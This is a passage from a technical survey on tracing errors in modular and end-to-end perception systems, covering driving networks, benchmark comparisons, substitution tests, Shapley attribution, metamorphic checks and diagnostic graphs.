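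Newer networks have the same problem. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines crashes by DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive in the same simulator. In about 96% of the crashes, the network had detected the other vehicle. The proposed repair is to freeze the perception layers and retrain only the planning layers. Here readable outputs helped people locate errors inside a jointly trained network, in part because these planners take the detections as input.

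In other networks, the planner does not use the readable outputs at all. Weng and colleagues designed PARA-Drive so that mapping, motion prediction and occupancy run alongside the planner, which receives only the grid and information about the car itself. An operator can switch off the three modules while the car is driving without changing the plan. Including them in training still helps, because it forces useful information into the grid. In one comparison, leaving out occupancy raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%. An object list from PARA-Drive can suggest what the grid contains, but an error in the list cannot have caused a bad plan.

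Designers sometimes intend a module's output to influence the system's behavior, but it has little effect. *MAP* (2025) reports that switching off the outputs of several modules in a baseline driving network barely changed its planning, and suggests that the network wasn't using them properly.

The same issue arises when the readable output is text. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a driving network with a language model that comments on the scene. During training, a small substitute module learns to produce internal arrays like the language model's. The language model can then be removed without affecting the driving, so the planner doesn't need the written commentary.

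UniAD's occupancy forecast is a readable output that directly affects the planned path, because the final calculation uses it to adjust that path. Whether this adjustment helps depends on the test. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it cut the collision rate at three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%. Using stricter scoring, Weng and colleagues found that removing the adjustment lowered the average collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%, and that the adjustment often produced zigzag paths near several objects. But in NeuroNCAP, where the networks had to drive, this kind of correction prevented many crashes with stationary vehicles and a few head-on crashes.

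### What the driving companies build

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used to have many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale, and recommends fewer, larger models. This complicates Mobileye's use of Waymo as evidence for a hand-designed description of the scene.

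Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The parts exchange learned arrays of numbers, and Waymo can train them end to end. But the system also outputs objects, attributes and road elements in readable form, which Waymo uses for safety checks while driving, for simulation and for evaluation. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

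The readable outputs are therefore useful in Waymo's system even if the path comes from the learned arrays. The protection this gives depends on where the validation layer gets its information. If the layer relies on the same encoder and the encoder misses a pedestrian, the path may pass the check. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not explain in either post whether it has its own perception.

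Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo hasn't published the tests behind this claim. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

Tesla went further towards a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that Tesla used to work with explicit modules "because it was so much easier to debug". He said the company changed because it found human values very hard to write down as code. His admission about debugging is notable because he was defending end-to-end driving, although it is a recollection and not a measurement. Tesla has since built other ways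 to inspect and test its network. Teslarati describes a neural simulator and a tool that reconstructs the scene in 3D within milliseconds. Engineers can compare the reconstruction with the real street, but this doesn't show whether the driving decision depended on the reconstruction.

Wayve, a British company, also trains one model for the whole driving task. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company, which wants to supply many manufacturers. That is a good commercial reason for one general model, but it has little to do with whether anyone can trace the model's errors.

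NVIDIA sells both designs together, describing its driving software as a safety-certified perception and planning system paired with an end-to-end one. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to NVIDIA, the end-to-end system does the core driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel as a guardrail. Alpamayo 2 Super, one of NVIDIA's models for developers, can produce a written chain of reasoning along with a path for the car. NVIDIA says a separate component generates the path from the model's internal representation, so a sensible written explanation doesn't prove that the path followed from it.

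Modular and end-to-end designs have moved towards each other. Waymo replaced many small modules with large models that it can train together, and NVIDIA put a conventional system next to its end-to-end one. Mobileye has suggested adding a subsystem that bypasses its readable scene description. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used perception modules as teachers during training and dropped them for driving, which improved all six driving networks they tried. It is now more useful for an auditor to ask which readable outputs exist in the running car, and what depends on them, than whether the system is modular or end-to-end.

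### A closed-loop comparison

Open-loop scores are weak evidence of how a system would drive, so the fairest comparisons are closed-loop, meaning that the system controls a real or simulated car and its decisions affect what happens next. Holtz and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, published a large closed-loop comparison in March 2026. It uses Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each with one difficult situation, such as merging or giving way to an ambulance. The main measure is the share of routes that a system completes successfully.

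| System | Learned from | Sensors | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Think2Drive | 6 cameras | 15.0% |
| UniAD | Think2Drive | 6 cameras | 16.4% |
| HiP-AD | Think2Drive | 6 cameras | 69.1% |
| SimLingo | PDM-lite | 1 camera | 67.3% |
| BevAD, standard data | PDM-lite | 6 cameras | 55.3% |
| BevAD, more data | PDM-lite | 6 cameras | 72.7% |

The systems learned to imitate the driving of Think2Drive and PDM-lite, automatic drivers with access to the simulator's ground truth. BevAD is Holtz and colleagues' own system. SimLingo uses a language model that outputs reasoning and actions directly.

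SimLingo and UniAD learned from different drivers, with different cameras and different labels, so comparing only these two doesn't show that named stages make driving much worse. HiP-AD learned from the same driver as UniAD, with the same number of cameras and the same kinds of labels, and it completed four times as many routes. BevAD, which has a separate detector and planner, did best of all. More fundamentally, comparing these systems doesn't isolate the effect of modularity, because none of them is a conventional pipeline that passes an object list to an independently built planner. Holtz and colleagues call UniAD and VAD "modular baselines", and *Lao Siji* (2026) also uses UniAD to represent modular driving, although UniAD is a jointly trained network.

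Holtz and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment on the interface between perception and planning, varying only how many pieces of the feature grid reached the planner.

| Pieces of the grid passed to the planner | Successful routes | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

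Passing less information to the planner made the car drive much better, until compression removed something the planner needed. The open-loop error barely reflected the improvement. Holtz and colleagues suspect that with the full grid, the planner memorised irrelevant landmarks from its training routes. A planner with limited training data can learn more easily from input with the distractions removed, much as Mobileye argues about its scene description. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since the smaller interface contains no extra information.

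To save time, Holtz and colleagues trained the perception encoder on object detection first and froze it before they trained the planner, so errors in driving never changed the encoder. The 57.4% came from a perception module trained on its own task and connected to a planner through an interface that people can't read. Advocates of single networks usually defend joint training and unreadable interfaces together, but a system can have either without the other. This result supports only a wide, but not too wide, interface.

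Other comparisons have similar problems. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran a modular system and an end-to-end one on the same small car, but the modular one detected obstacles with lidar and the end-to-end one used a camera. This didn't matter for their purpose, which was to study how well simulation matches reality. NeuroNCAP is closer to a controlled test because the hand-written rule and the trained planner used the same perception network. But it changed both the planner and the interface, and a rule that avoids a stationary vehicle well may be useless at a busy junction. Outside driving, De Fauw and colleagues' two equally accurate eye-scan systems are a cleaner comparison because one team built both for the same scanner and the same decision, although the modular one had extra labels.

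## Finding the faulty module by substituting corrected outputs

A log can show which modules made errors, but an investigator needs to know which errors changed the outcome, because most do no harm. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) took 100 simulated drives that had ended safely and resized or shifted the boxes from the car's detector by up to 20%. In three repeats, only 3, 1 and 9 of the drives failed. But even a small error can do a lot of harm, like the 30 cm detector error that made a pedestrian seem to be running into the road.

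A substitution test answers this by experiment. The investigator replaces one module's output with a corrected one, reruns everything that depends on it, and sees whether the final output improves. For a single failure, the procedure is:

1. Put the modules in order, so that each comes after the modules it takes input from.
2. Replace the first module's output with the correct one and rerun the rest.
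3. If the final output is now right, stop. Correcting that module was enough.
4. If it is still wrong, keep the correction and do the same with the next module.

The procedure always ends, because correcting the last module's output makes the final output right by definition. For the misplaced pedestrian, step 2 gives the tracker her exact positions. Her speed then comes out right, so the investigator stops at the detector, even though its error was too small to stand out in the log.

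If two modules are at fault, however, the procedure stops at the later one. An investigator can instead test each module alone, undoing each correction before making the next, but that can be just as misleading.

### When two modules fail together

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector pass their lists to a fusion module, which reports a pedestrian only if both detectors list her. Out of 100 pedestrians, both detectors find 70 and both miss the other 30. A bug in the fusion module loses 10 of the 70, so the system reports 60. The middle column shows the effect of correcting the detectors. The last column is for a fusion module that has the same bug but accepts a pedestrian from either list.

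| Corrected | Reported if fusion needs both lists | Reported if fusion accepts either list |
|---|---|---|
| neither detector | 60 | 60 |
| camera only | 60 | 90 |
| lidar only | 60 | 90 |
| both detectors | 90 | 90 |

When fusion needs correct lists from both detectors, correcting only one detector changes nothing, and an investigator might conclude that both work properly. Correcting them one after the other attributes the whole 30-point gain to whichever is corrected second.

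Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove the dependence on order by averaging over every possible order. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, use them to compare modules in language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. If $N$ is the set of modules and $v(S)$ is the system's score when the modules in $S$ have been replaced, the share of module $i$ is

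$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With two detectors there are only two orders, so the camera's share is

$$\phi_{\text{camera}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(60-60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(90-60) = 15$$

The lidar detector's share is also 15, and together they account for the 30 points.

Shapley values divide the blame fairly, but they don't predict what a repair would achieve. Repairing the camera detector alone gains nothing, even though its share is 15 points. If fusion accepts either list, the Shapley values are again 15 and 15, but repairing one detector gains all 30 points and repairing the second adds nothing. The two cases call for different repairs but have the same shares, so engineers need to see the whole table.

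Filling in the table can take many test runs. Each module is either corrected or not, so $n$ modules have $2^n$ combinations, and someone has to rerun the test set for each one. Yang and colleagues' agents have four modules, which makes 16 combinations, but twenty modules would make more than a million. Investigators can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders of correcting the modules, but they still need a correct output for every module. Yang and colleagues avoided that by replacing modules that ran on a small language model with versions that ran on another model. This takes less work, but it measures the benefit of a particular upgrade rather than the total harm done by a module's errors.

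A single test that finds no improvement is also hard to interpret when a later module is weak. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, gives an example from an agent that invests in a simulated market. One module estimates whether the market is in a crisis, and it often misses crises. Replacing its estimates with the truth barely changed the agent's risk-adjusted return (+0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15). But the next module, which generates possible future returns, preserved only 29% of the real difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so the benefit of better estimates may have been lost there. Alzahrani therefore records the result as "unresolved" and does not conclude that the first module is sound. The same caution applies to correcting a detector's output when a poor tracker might discard the corrections.

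### A captioning system repaired by hand

The most thorough substitution test on a vision pipeline is still an old one. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three modules:

- The visual detector looks at the photograph and lists words for what it shows, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
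- The language model turns those words into the 500 captions it rates most likely, without access to the photograph.
- The reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best match.

Paid online workers supplied the corrections for 1,000 photographs. For the detector, they added and removed objects and activities. For the language model, they marked captions that were ungrammatical or described something implausible, and Nushi and colleagues removed those from the list. Workers marked these captions without seeing the photographs, because the language model doesn't take photographs as input. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. After each correction, Nushi and colleagues reran the later modules and had workers rate the new captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5.

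| Corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 57.8% | |
| visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| all three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers wrongly expected improvements to the detector to matter more than improvements to the reranker. Correcting the outputs of all three modules and rating the results cost $1,850. Correcting the language model's outputs accounted for $900 of that and produced the smallest gain. The total is still small compared with the cost of spending months on the wrong module.

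The reranker's result needs some care, though, because the reranker is the last module and a person who does its job can make up for earlier mistakes. In one example, the detector gave the word "blender" a fairly low score for a photograph with no blender in it, but the language model wrote a caption with a blender and the reranker chose that caption. A person in the reranker's place would have picked another caption, and the test would have counted this as a gain for the reranker, although all three modules contributed to the error. The 15.8-point figure is therefore good evidence that a better reranker would help, but weaker evidence that the reranker caused that many of the failures.

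Reranking also has a limit, since for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers said that none of the ten captions was a good fit.

Some corrections made the captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model wrote a caption about a person, because it gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses.

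Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. The drop was only seven photographs and could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found that the language model often failed to build sensible sentences from the corrected verbs, producing captions like "A woman holding an office". Correcting both objects and activities gave 68.0%, a little worse than correcting the objects alone.

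The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, but the modules may still interact a lot. If correcting either the detector or the reranker would fix a photograph's caption, that photograph counts twice in the sum, whereas one that needs both corrections isn't counted at all. With 100 photographs of the first kind and 116 of the second, the joint gain would exceed the sum by 16 photographs, the difference that Nushi and colleagues found. The difference would be the same with none of the first kind and 16 of the second. Captions that a correction made worse complicate the count further.

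Computing Shapley values requires all eight combinations of corrections, but the main results cover only five. Testing corrections to the detector and language model together would have been especially useful, because Nushi and colleagues concluded that the language model's weaknesses held back improvements to the detector.

Even with every correction in place, 13.1% of captions were unsatisfactory. One photograph showed a guitar, but "guitar" was not in the system's vocabulary, so the caption could not mention it. In another, "horse" was on the list from the start, but no caption described the unusual scene correctly. Problems like these come from the system's design, and correcting an existing module's output does not fix them.

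### Substitution inside one detector

The same idea works on the errors of a single module. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sort a detector's errors into six types, correct one type at a time, and measure how much the detector's score rises:

$$\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP$$

$AP$ is average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it raises false alarms, especially confident ones. $AP_o$ is the score after correction $o$. To judge a box's position, Bolya and colleagues divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. They count the box as well placed if the result is at least 0.5, badly placed if it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and background if it is less than 0.1. The gains below are for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector that scored 61.7 on COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs.

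| Error type | What the detector did | Gain if corrected |
|---|---|---|
| classification | put a box in the right place but gave it the wrong class | 3.3 |
| localisation | gave the right class but placed the box badly | 6.2 |
| both | gave the wrong class and placed the box badly | 1.2 |
| duplicate | put a second box on an object it had already found | 0.2 |
| background | put a box where there was no object | 4.1 |
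| missed | did not find the object, for none of the reasons above | 7.0 |

The gains from the separate corrections add up to 22.0 points, but correcting everything together would raise the score by 38.3 points, to 100. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since a correction usually raises the score more when others have already been made. For example, if a detector reports 50 real objects and 50 false ones, removing 10 false ones raises the share of correct reports from 50% to 56%. If it reports 50 real objects and only 10 false ones, removing those 10 raises the share from 83% to 100%.

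COCO's own analysis tool corrects one error type after another and keeps each correction, so the order matters a great deal. It corrects background errors near the end, which makes them look very important. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of background and classification errors, background errors looked much less important. They prefer to start from the original detector for each correction, because engineers never get to remove every error of one type before they start on the next.

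Another problem with TIDE, and with any substitution test, is that the "correct" answers may be wrong. Bolya and colleagues looked at Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident localisation errors and found that 30 were due to bad labels. For background errors, it was 50 out of 100. Some of the bad labels were simple mistakes, such as unlabelled doughnuts, while others were matters of opinion, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person.

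The type of an error may not reveal its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced errors through the internal stages of detectors and found that most errors in TIDE's localisation category came from the part that classifies objects. For example, a detector might propose several boxes for a car, and its classifier might reject the best-placed one. An engineer who saw the localisation figure and tried to improve box placement would then be working on the wrong part.

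### Crashes in a simulator

In driving, simulators make substitution much easier, because they hold the true position of every vehicle and can run the same crash again. Wang and colleagues used a simulator to test Pylot, an open-source driving system with modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Their tool searches for collisions in which only one module made a significant error in the half second before impact. It then reruns each collision with correct outputs for that module, starting from the module's first error in that half second.

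| Module | Collisions found (average of three runs) | Collisions that correct outputs prevented |
|---|---|---|
| perception | 55.3 | 89.2% |
| prediction | 75.3 | 89.3% |
| planning | 71.7 | 100% |
| control | 14.3 | 100% |

The results for perception and prediction are good evidence that the tool usually found the right module. The 100% scores for planning and control are much weaker evidence, because braking in time would also prevent many collisions caused by perception errors. Wang and colleagues used immediate braking as the "correct" output for both modules, since a car has no single correct plan.

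These collisions were also unusually easy to diagnose, because the tool had selected them for having one faulty module. Wang and colleagues first ran two existing testing tools that look for any kind of collision. The one-module pattern did not fit 47 of 98 collisions from one tool and 190 of 265 from the other. Most of those exceptions involved errors in several modules. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary crashes, and Wang and colleagues leave crashes with several faulty modules to future work.

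Wang and colleagues also have to define the correct output for a module that received bad input. If perception places a car one metre too far left, the prediction module could be expected to forecast either the car's real path or one that starts from the wrong place. To decide whether prediction was at fault, they shift the true path by perception's error and compare the forecast with that, so they don't blame prediction for a mistake that came from perception. When they rerun a crash to test the prediction module, however, they replace its forecast with the true path, so the correction can also undo some of perception's mistake.

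### Vision pipelines and multimodal agents since 2025

Most of the recent substitution tests on vision systems involve vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *PCFBench* (2026) tests a pipeline of such models on the design of optical components. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, the pipeline scored 0.380 end to end when each stage received correct results from the stages before it, and 0.215 when each received the pipeline's own results. Inherited errors lowered the score by 0.165, but the pipeline did poorly even without them. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) tests questions about sets of 16 images, supplying two kinds of intermediate information separately, together and not at all. It can therefore detect interactions between the two that would be missed by testing each alone.

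Many researchers remove modules instead of correcting them. Bi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Visual Reasoning*, built an agent that calls separate tools to read text, describe images and run calculations. Without the text reader, the agent's score on a set of visual maths problems fell from 74.2 to 66.7, the largest drop for any tool. The drop shows how much the agent relies on the text reader, but not how often the text reader is wrong, because removing a flawless module that everything else depends on would lower the score even more.

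Multimodal agents, which look at a screen or a room and then act, are harder to diagnose because an error may do its damage much later. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent filling in an expenses form that misread an employee's grade on a worksheet at step 26, taking it as A when it was B. The agent then applied the wrong allowance at step 75 and entered an inflated amount at step 83. Someone who looked only at the end of the run would see an arithmetic problem.

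Correcting every step of such a run by hand would take too long, so most researchers ask another model to read the record and name the faulty step. Zhao and colleagues tested five models on 270 failed runs, some on computers and some in simulated rooms. The best score for finding the source was 41 out of 100, with partial credit for getting close. The models' explanations sounded much more accurate than that. For one of the best set-ups, the record supported the explanation of how the error spread about 85% of the time, but the explanation scored only 15 out of 100 for matching the actual sequence of events.

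*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 204 failed runs on desktop computers. Two people who labelled the runs separately chose the same step 86% of the time, but they were checking suggestions from a debugging program, which may have made them agree more. On the 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, models found the exact step in 21–24% of cases when they received the whole record at once, and in 25–29% when they could inspect the screenshots step by step. They correctly named the broad type of error, such as perception or reasoning, in 54–61% of cases.

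Scores are higher for teams of language-model agents. *BLADE* (2026) reports 57.6% for finding the faulty step and 66.8% for finding the responsible agent, averaged over five sets of failures. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the multimodal results.

All these scores measure agreement with a label, so they are only as reliable as the labels. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checked some labels by restarting failed runs from different points and measuring how often the agent went on to succeed. If a step caused the failure, the success rate should drop at that step. The rate did not drop at 9 of 12 steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of 10 that a person had blamed. Three models from different families also named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. The samples are small, but they suggest that even careful reading of a run's record is a poor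 substitute for rerunning the agent.

Other researchers create failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro* is a set of 12,326 failed runs, some with images and video. According to *ReCast* (2026), the set was built by replaying successful runs up to some point, inserting an error, and keeping only the runs that then failed. *AgenTracer* also inserts errors, and it replays failed runs with changes to see what would have made them succeed. The labels in both come from experiments rather than opinion. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

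Knowing the cause helps agents recover, but most runs still fail. Zhang and colleagues restarted the Claude runs one step before the faulty step. The agent succeeded in 13.9% of them without a diagnosis and in 31.9% with a human one. When a model chose the restart point and wrote the diagnosis, the agent succeeded in 28.5%, so a diagnosis can be useful even when it names the wrong step. Zhao and colleagues also gave agents correct diagnoses, and the agents succeeded in about 31–32% of runs. In one case, the agent was told that it had wrongly picked up a plate when the task was to move a plum, but it moved the plate again on the second attempt.

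### What a substitution test needs

The interface between modules must be readable, because a person or a program has to supply the corrected output. A worker can delete "computer" from a list of words, and a simulator can supply the correct box for a car. Nobody can write by hand the array of numbers that UniAD's tracking stage should have passed to its planner. An investigator could correct the boxes that UniAD decodes from those arrays, but this wouldn't change the plan, because the planner doesn't use the boxes.

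The test also requires knowing the correct intermediate output. This is easy for objects in a photograph but harder for a forecast. If a pedestrian stopped at the kerb, a forecast that gave her a 30% chance of crossing may still have been a good one. Replacing it with what she did gives the planner information that no real module could provide, so the test exaggerates what a better forecasting module would achieve. The test doesn't show whether a retrained module would bring the same gain as a perfect one.

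Nushi and colleagues restrict their method to systems without feedback loops. In a design like Luthra's, where later modules send information back to earlier ones, the next cycle may overwrite a corrected output. An investigator could treat each cycle as a new set of modules, but three modules running for five cycles would then count as 15, with 32,768 combinations of corrections. Driving also creates a feedback loop, because a car that brakes earlier gets different camera images from then on. A simulator can generate those images, but a recording of a real crash doesn't contain them.

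The system also has to behave the same way when it is rerun. *Executable Prefix Values* could reconstruct only 70 of 94 agent runs, because the others' outputs changed between runs. If a crash sometimes disappears without any correction, an investigator has to repeat each test many times before concluding that a correction fixed it.

Engineers can usually meet these conditions on labelled test data or in a simulator, but not while a car is on the road, because nobody supplies the correct outputs there. They then have to rely on comparisons between modules or on metamorphic relations, which are rules for how an output should change when someone alters the input in a known way.

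## Locating faults without known answers: perturbation tests and cross-checks

Engineers who don't have the correct answers can still look for outputs that should agree but don't. They can run a module on an image and on an altered copy, or compare two modules' outputs for the same street. If the outputs contradict each other and the rule behind the comparison is sound, at least one of them is wrong. Working out which module caused the contradiction is much harder.

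### Corrupting the input

Metamorphic relations can be simple. For example, adding light fog to a photograph should not change the system's label from "cyclist" to "dog", and an engineer can check this without knowing whether the photograph shows a cyclist.

Chowdhury and D’Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use metamorphic relations to divide the blame between modules. Their main example is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track and passes certain kinds to one of five classifiers, one of which reads the number on a speed sign. SETA works as follows:

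1. Run the system on a clean image and record what every module puts out.
2. Corrupt the image, for example with artificial snow or blur, and run the system again.
3. Check each module's two outputs against its metamorphic relations.
4. Repeat this for many images and corruptions, and count how often each module breaks a relation.

A classifier has to give the same label on the clean and corrupted images. On the corrupted image, the detector may list only objects that it also found in the clean image, with the same classes and with boxes that overlap the originals by more than 90%. It may also call only classifiers that it called on the clean image.

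Let $Z_i = 1$ if module $i$ breaks any of its relations in a run, and 0 otherwise. SETA counts the whole system as having failed, written $S = 0$, if any module breaks a relation. The scores are then

$$FC_i = \frac{\sum Z_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[S=0]}{\sum \mathbb{1}[S=0]}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

where the sums in $FC_i$ run over all images and corruptions. $FC_i$ is the fraction of failed runs in which module $i$ deviated, and $\alpha_i$ is its share of the blame.

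This is less informative than it looks. A run with $Z_i = 1$ always has $S = 0$, so the condition $S = 0$ in the numerator never excludes anything. If $N_i$ is the number of runs in which module $i$ deviated, the formula reduces to

$$\alpha_i = \frac{N_i}{\sum_j N_j}$$

SETA does not use the final output to decide whether the system has failed. If snow shifts a box so that it overlaps the original by only 89%, SETA records a system failure even if the classifier still reads the speed limit correctly.

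The count also doesn't separate a module that goes wrong by itself from one that receives bad input. Suppose that in 100 corrupted runs the detector deviates 60 times and the speed-sign classifier 40 times, and that 30 of the classifier's deviations happen because the detector drew the box in the wrong place. SETA gives the classifier 40% of the blame, although it caused only 10 of its 40 deviations. Engineers could distinguish the two cases by cropping the snowy image at the box from the clean run and giving that crop to the classifier. This would be a substitution test that uses the clean run's output in place of the correct one. Chowdhury and D’Souza leave such experiments to future work and say that their scores show correlation, not causation.

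A more serious gap in the detector's relations is that they forbid new objects but allow missing ones. When the detector finds nothing in fog, its empty list satisfies all four conditions, even if the system has missed a pedestrian.

A missed sign can count against the wrong module. When a run fails, the published algorithm adds a count against any module that ran on only one of the two versions of the image. If the detector misses a speed sign in the foggy version, the speed-sign classifier never runs on that version, so the classifier gets a count for the detector's error.

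### Checking SETA's published scores

Chowdhury and D’Souza made their railway test set by corrupting images from RailSem19, a public collection of scenes filmed from trains. Only two of the five classifiers ever ran. These are the published blame scores for four of the ten corruptions:

| Module | Impulse noise | Snow | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detector | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
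| speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| sum | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

If these were values of $\alpha_i$, each column would add up to 1, but the sums range from 0.10 to 1.05 across the ten corruptions. The numbers can't be values of $FC_i$ either, because at least one module deviates in every failed run, so the $FC_i$ values must add up to at least 1. They may be the fraction of tests in which each module deviated. That would still be useful for ranking the modules, but it isn't the quantity Chowdhury and D'Souza define.

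The pattern is also odd. Brightening an image usually harms a detector less than impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels across the image, yet brightness has the highest scores and impulse noise the lowest. The gap in the relations could explain this. If the noise makes the detector report almost no objects, little could break a relation.

Chowdhury and D'Souza also ran a check against ground truth, using three image classifiers and corrupted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They estimated accuracy as the fraction of outputs that stayed the same.

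| Classifier | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
| custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

All three estimates are within two points of the truth, which is good for a method that uses no labels. They are also all too high. If a classifier calls a cat a dog in both versions of the picture, its output hasn't changed, and the method counts it as correct. On the corrupted pictures,

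$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer twice}) - P(\text{wrong before, right after})$$

so the method works well when these two probabilities are small or nearly equal. It would do badly on a classifier that makes the same mistakes very consistently. SETA picked the custom network as the worst of the three, although VGG16's true accuracy was slightly lower. The difference is only 0.16 points, so this mistake matters little.

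The CIFAR-10 check doesn't show that SETA can locate an error in a pipeline, though, because the three classifiers form an ensemble. Each classifies the same picture, and the system combines their answers. No classifier receives another's output, so errors can't pass between them. A third experiment, on software that reads text in photographs, also measured consistency rather than identifying the source of an error. It tested how often the software's output stayed nearly the same under corruption.

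A direct test would be to damage one module on purpose and check whether SETA identifies it as the faulty one. Chowdhury and D'Souza don't report such a test. For now, SETA is better suited to finding which modules are sensitive to which kinds of weather than to finding the cause of a particular failure.

### Assertions about what modules put out

Checks that run while a car is driving usually compare outputs from the same scene. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for engineers to write such checks as short pieces of code. A model assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number, which is zero if nothing looks wrong and higher when the problem seems worse.

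One of their assertions projects lidar boxes onto the camera image and flags any without a matching camera detection. Another flags objects that flicker, such as a car that a detector finds in one video frame, misses in the next and finds again in the one after. A third flags heart-monitor diagnoses that switch back and forth too quickly, since European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

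Kang and colleagues wrote each assertion in at most 60 lines of code, and when an assertion reported an error, it was right in 88–100% of cases. The model was very confident in many of these errors, so a monitor that looked only for low confidence would have missed them. The 88–100% range measures precision, so it doesn't show how many errors the assertions missed. The example code for the camera and lidar check, for instance, loops over only the lidar boxes, so a pedestrian whom the camera sees and the lidar misses would never trigger it.

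Assertions also differ in how well they locate a fault. The flicker check involves a single detector, so a correct alarm means that detector is at fault. The check can also produce a suggested repair by filling in the missing box from the frames on either side. The camera and lidar check involves two detectors, and Kang and colleagues say only that at least one of them must be wrong.

### Combining many checks

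Antonante and colleagues try to trace faults to a particular module by combining many checks. They first list the ways each module and each output can fail, which they call failure modes. For example, the list of objects detected from camera images might miss an object, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong class. Each test covers some of these failure modes and returns either pass or fail. A diagnostic graph records which failure modes each test covers, along with anything else engineers know, such as that a wrong output means a fault in the module that produced it.

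The simplest way to read the results is to look for the smallest set of faults that could explain them. Let $f_i = 1$ if failure mode $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The program solves

$$\min_{f} \sum_i f_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in \text{scope}(t)} f_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every failed test } t$$

where $\text{scope}(t)$ is the set of failure modes that test $t$ covers. In words, every failed test needs at least one fault to account for it, and the program assumes no more faults than necessary. It also applies the rule that links outputs to their modules.

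With one test between a camera detector and a lidar detector, this doesn't help. If the test fails, a camera fault and a lidar fault explain it equally well. Adding a radar detector and testing every pair makes a big difference. Suppose a test fails when one detector lists a pedestrian and the other doesn't:

| What went wrong | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | pass | pass | pass |
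| camera misses her | fail | fail | pass |
| lidar misses her | fail | pass | fail |
| radar misses her | pass | fail | fail |
| camera and lidar both miss her | pass | fail | fail |
| all three miss her | pass | pass | pass |

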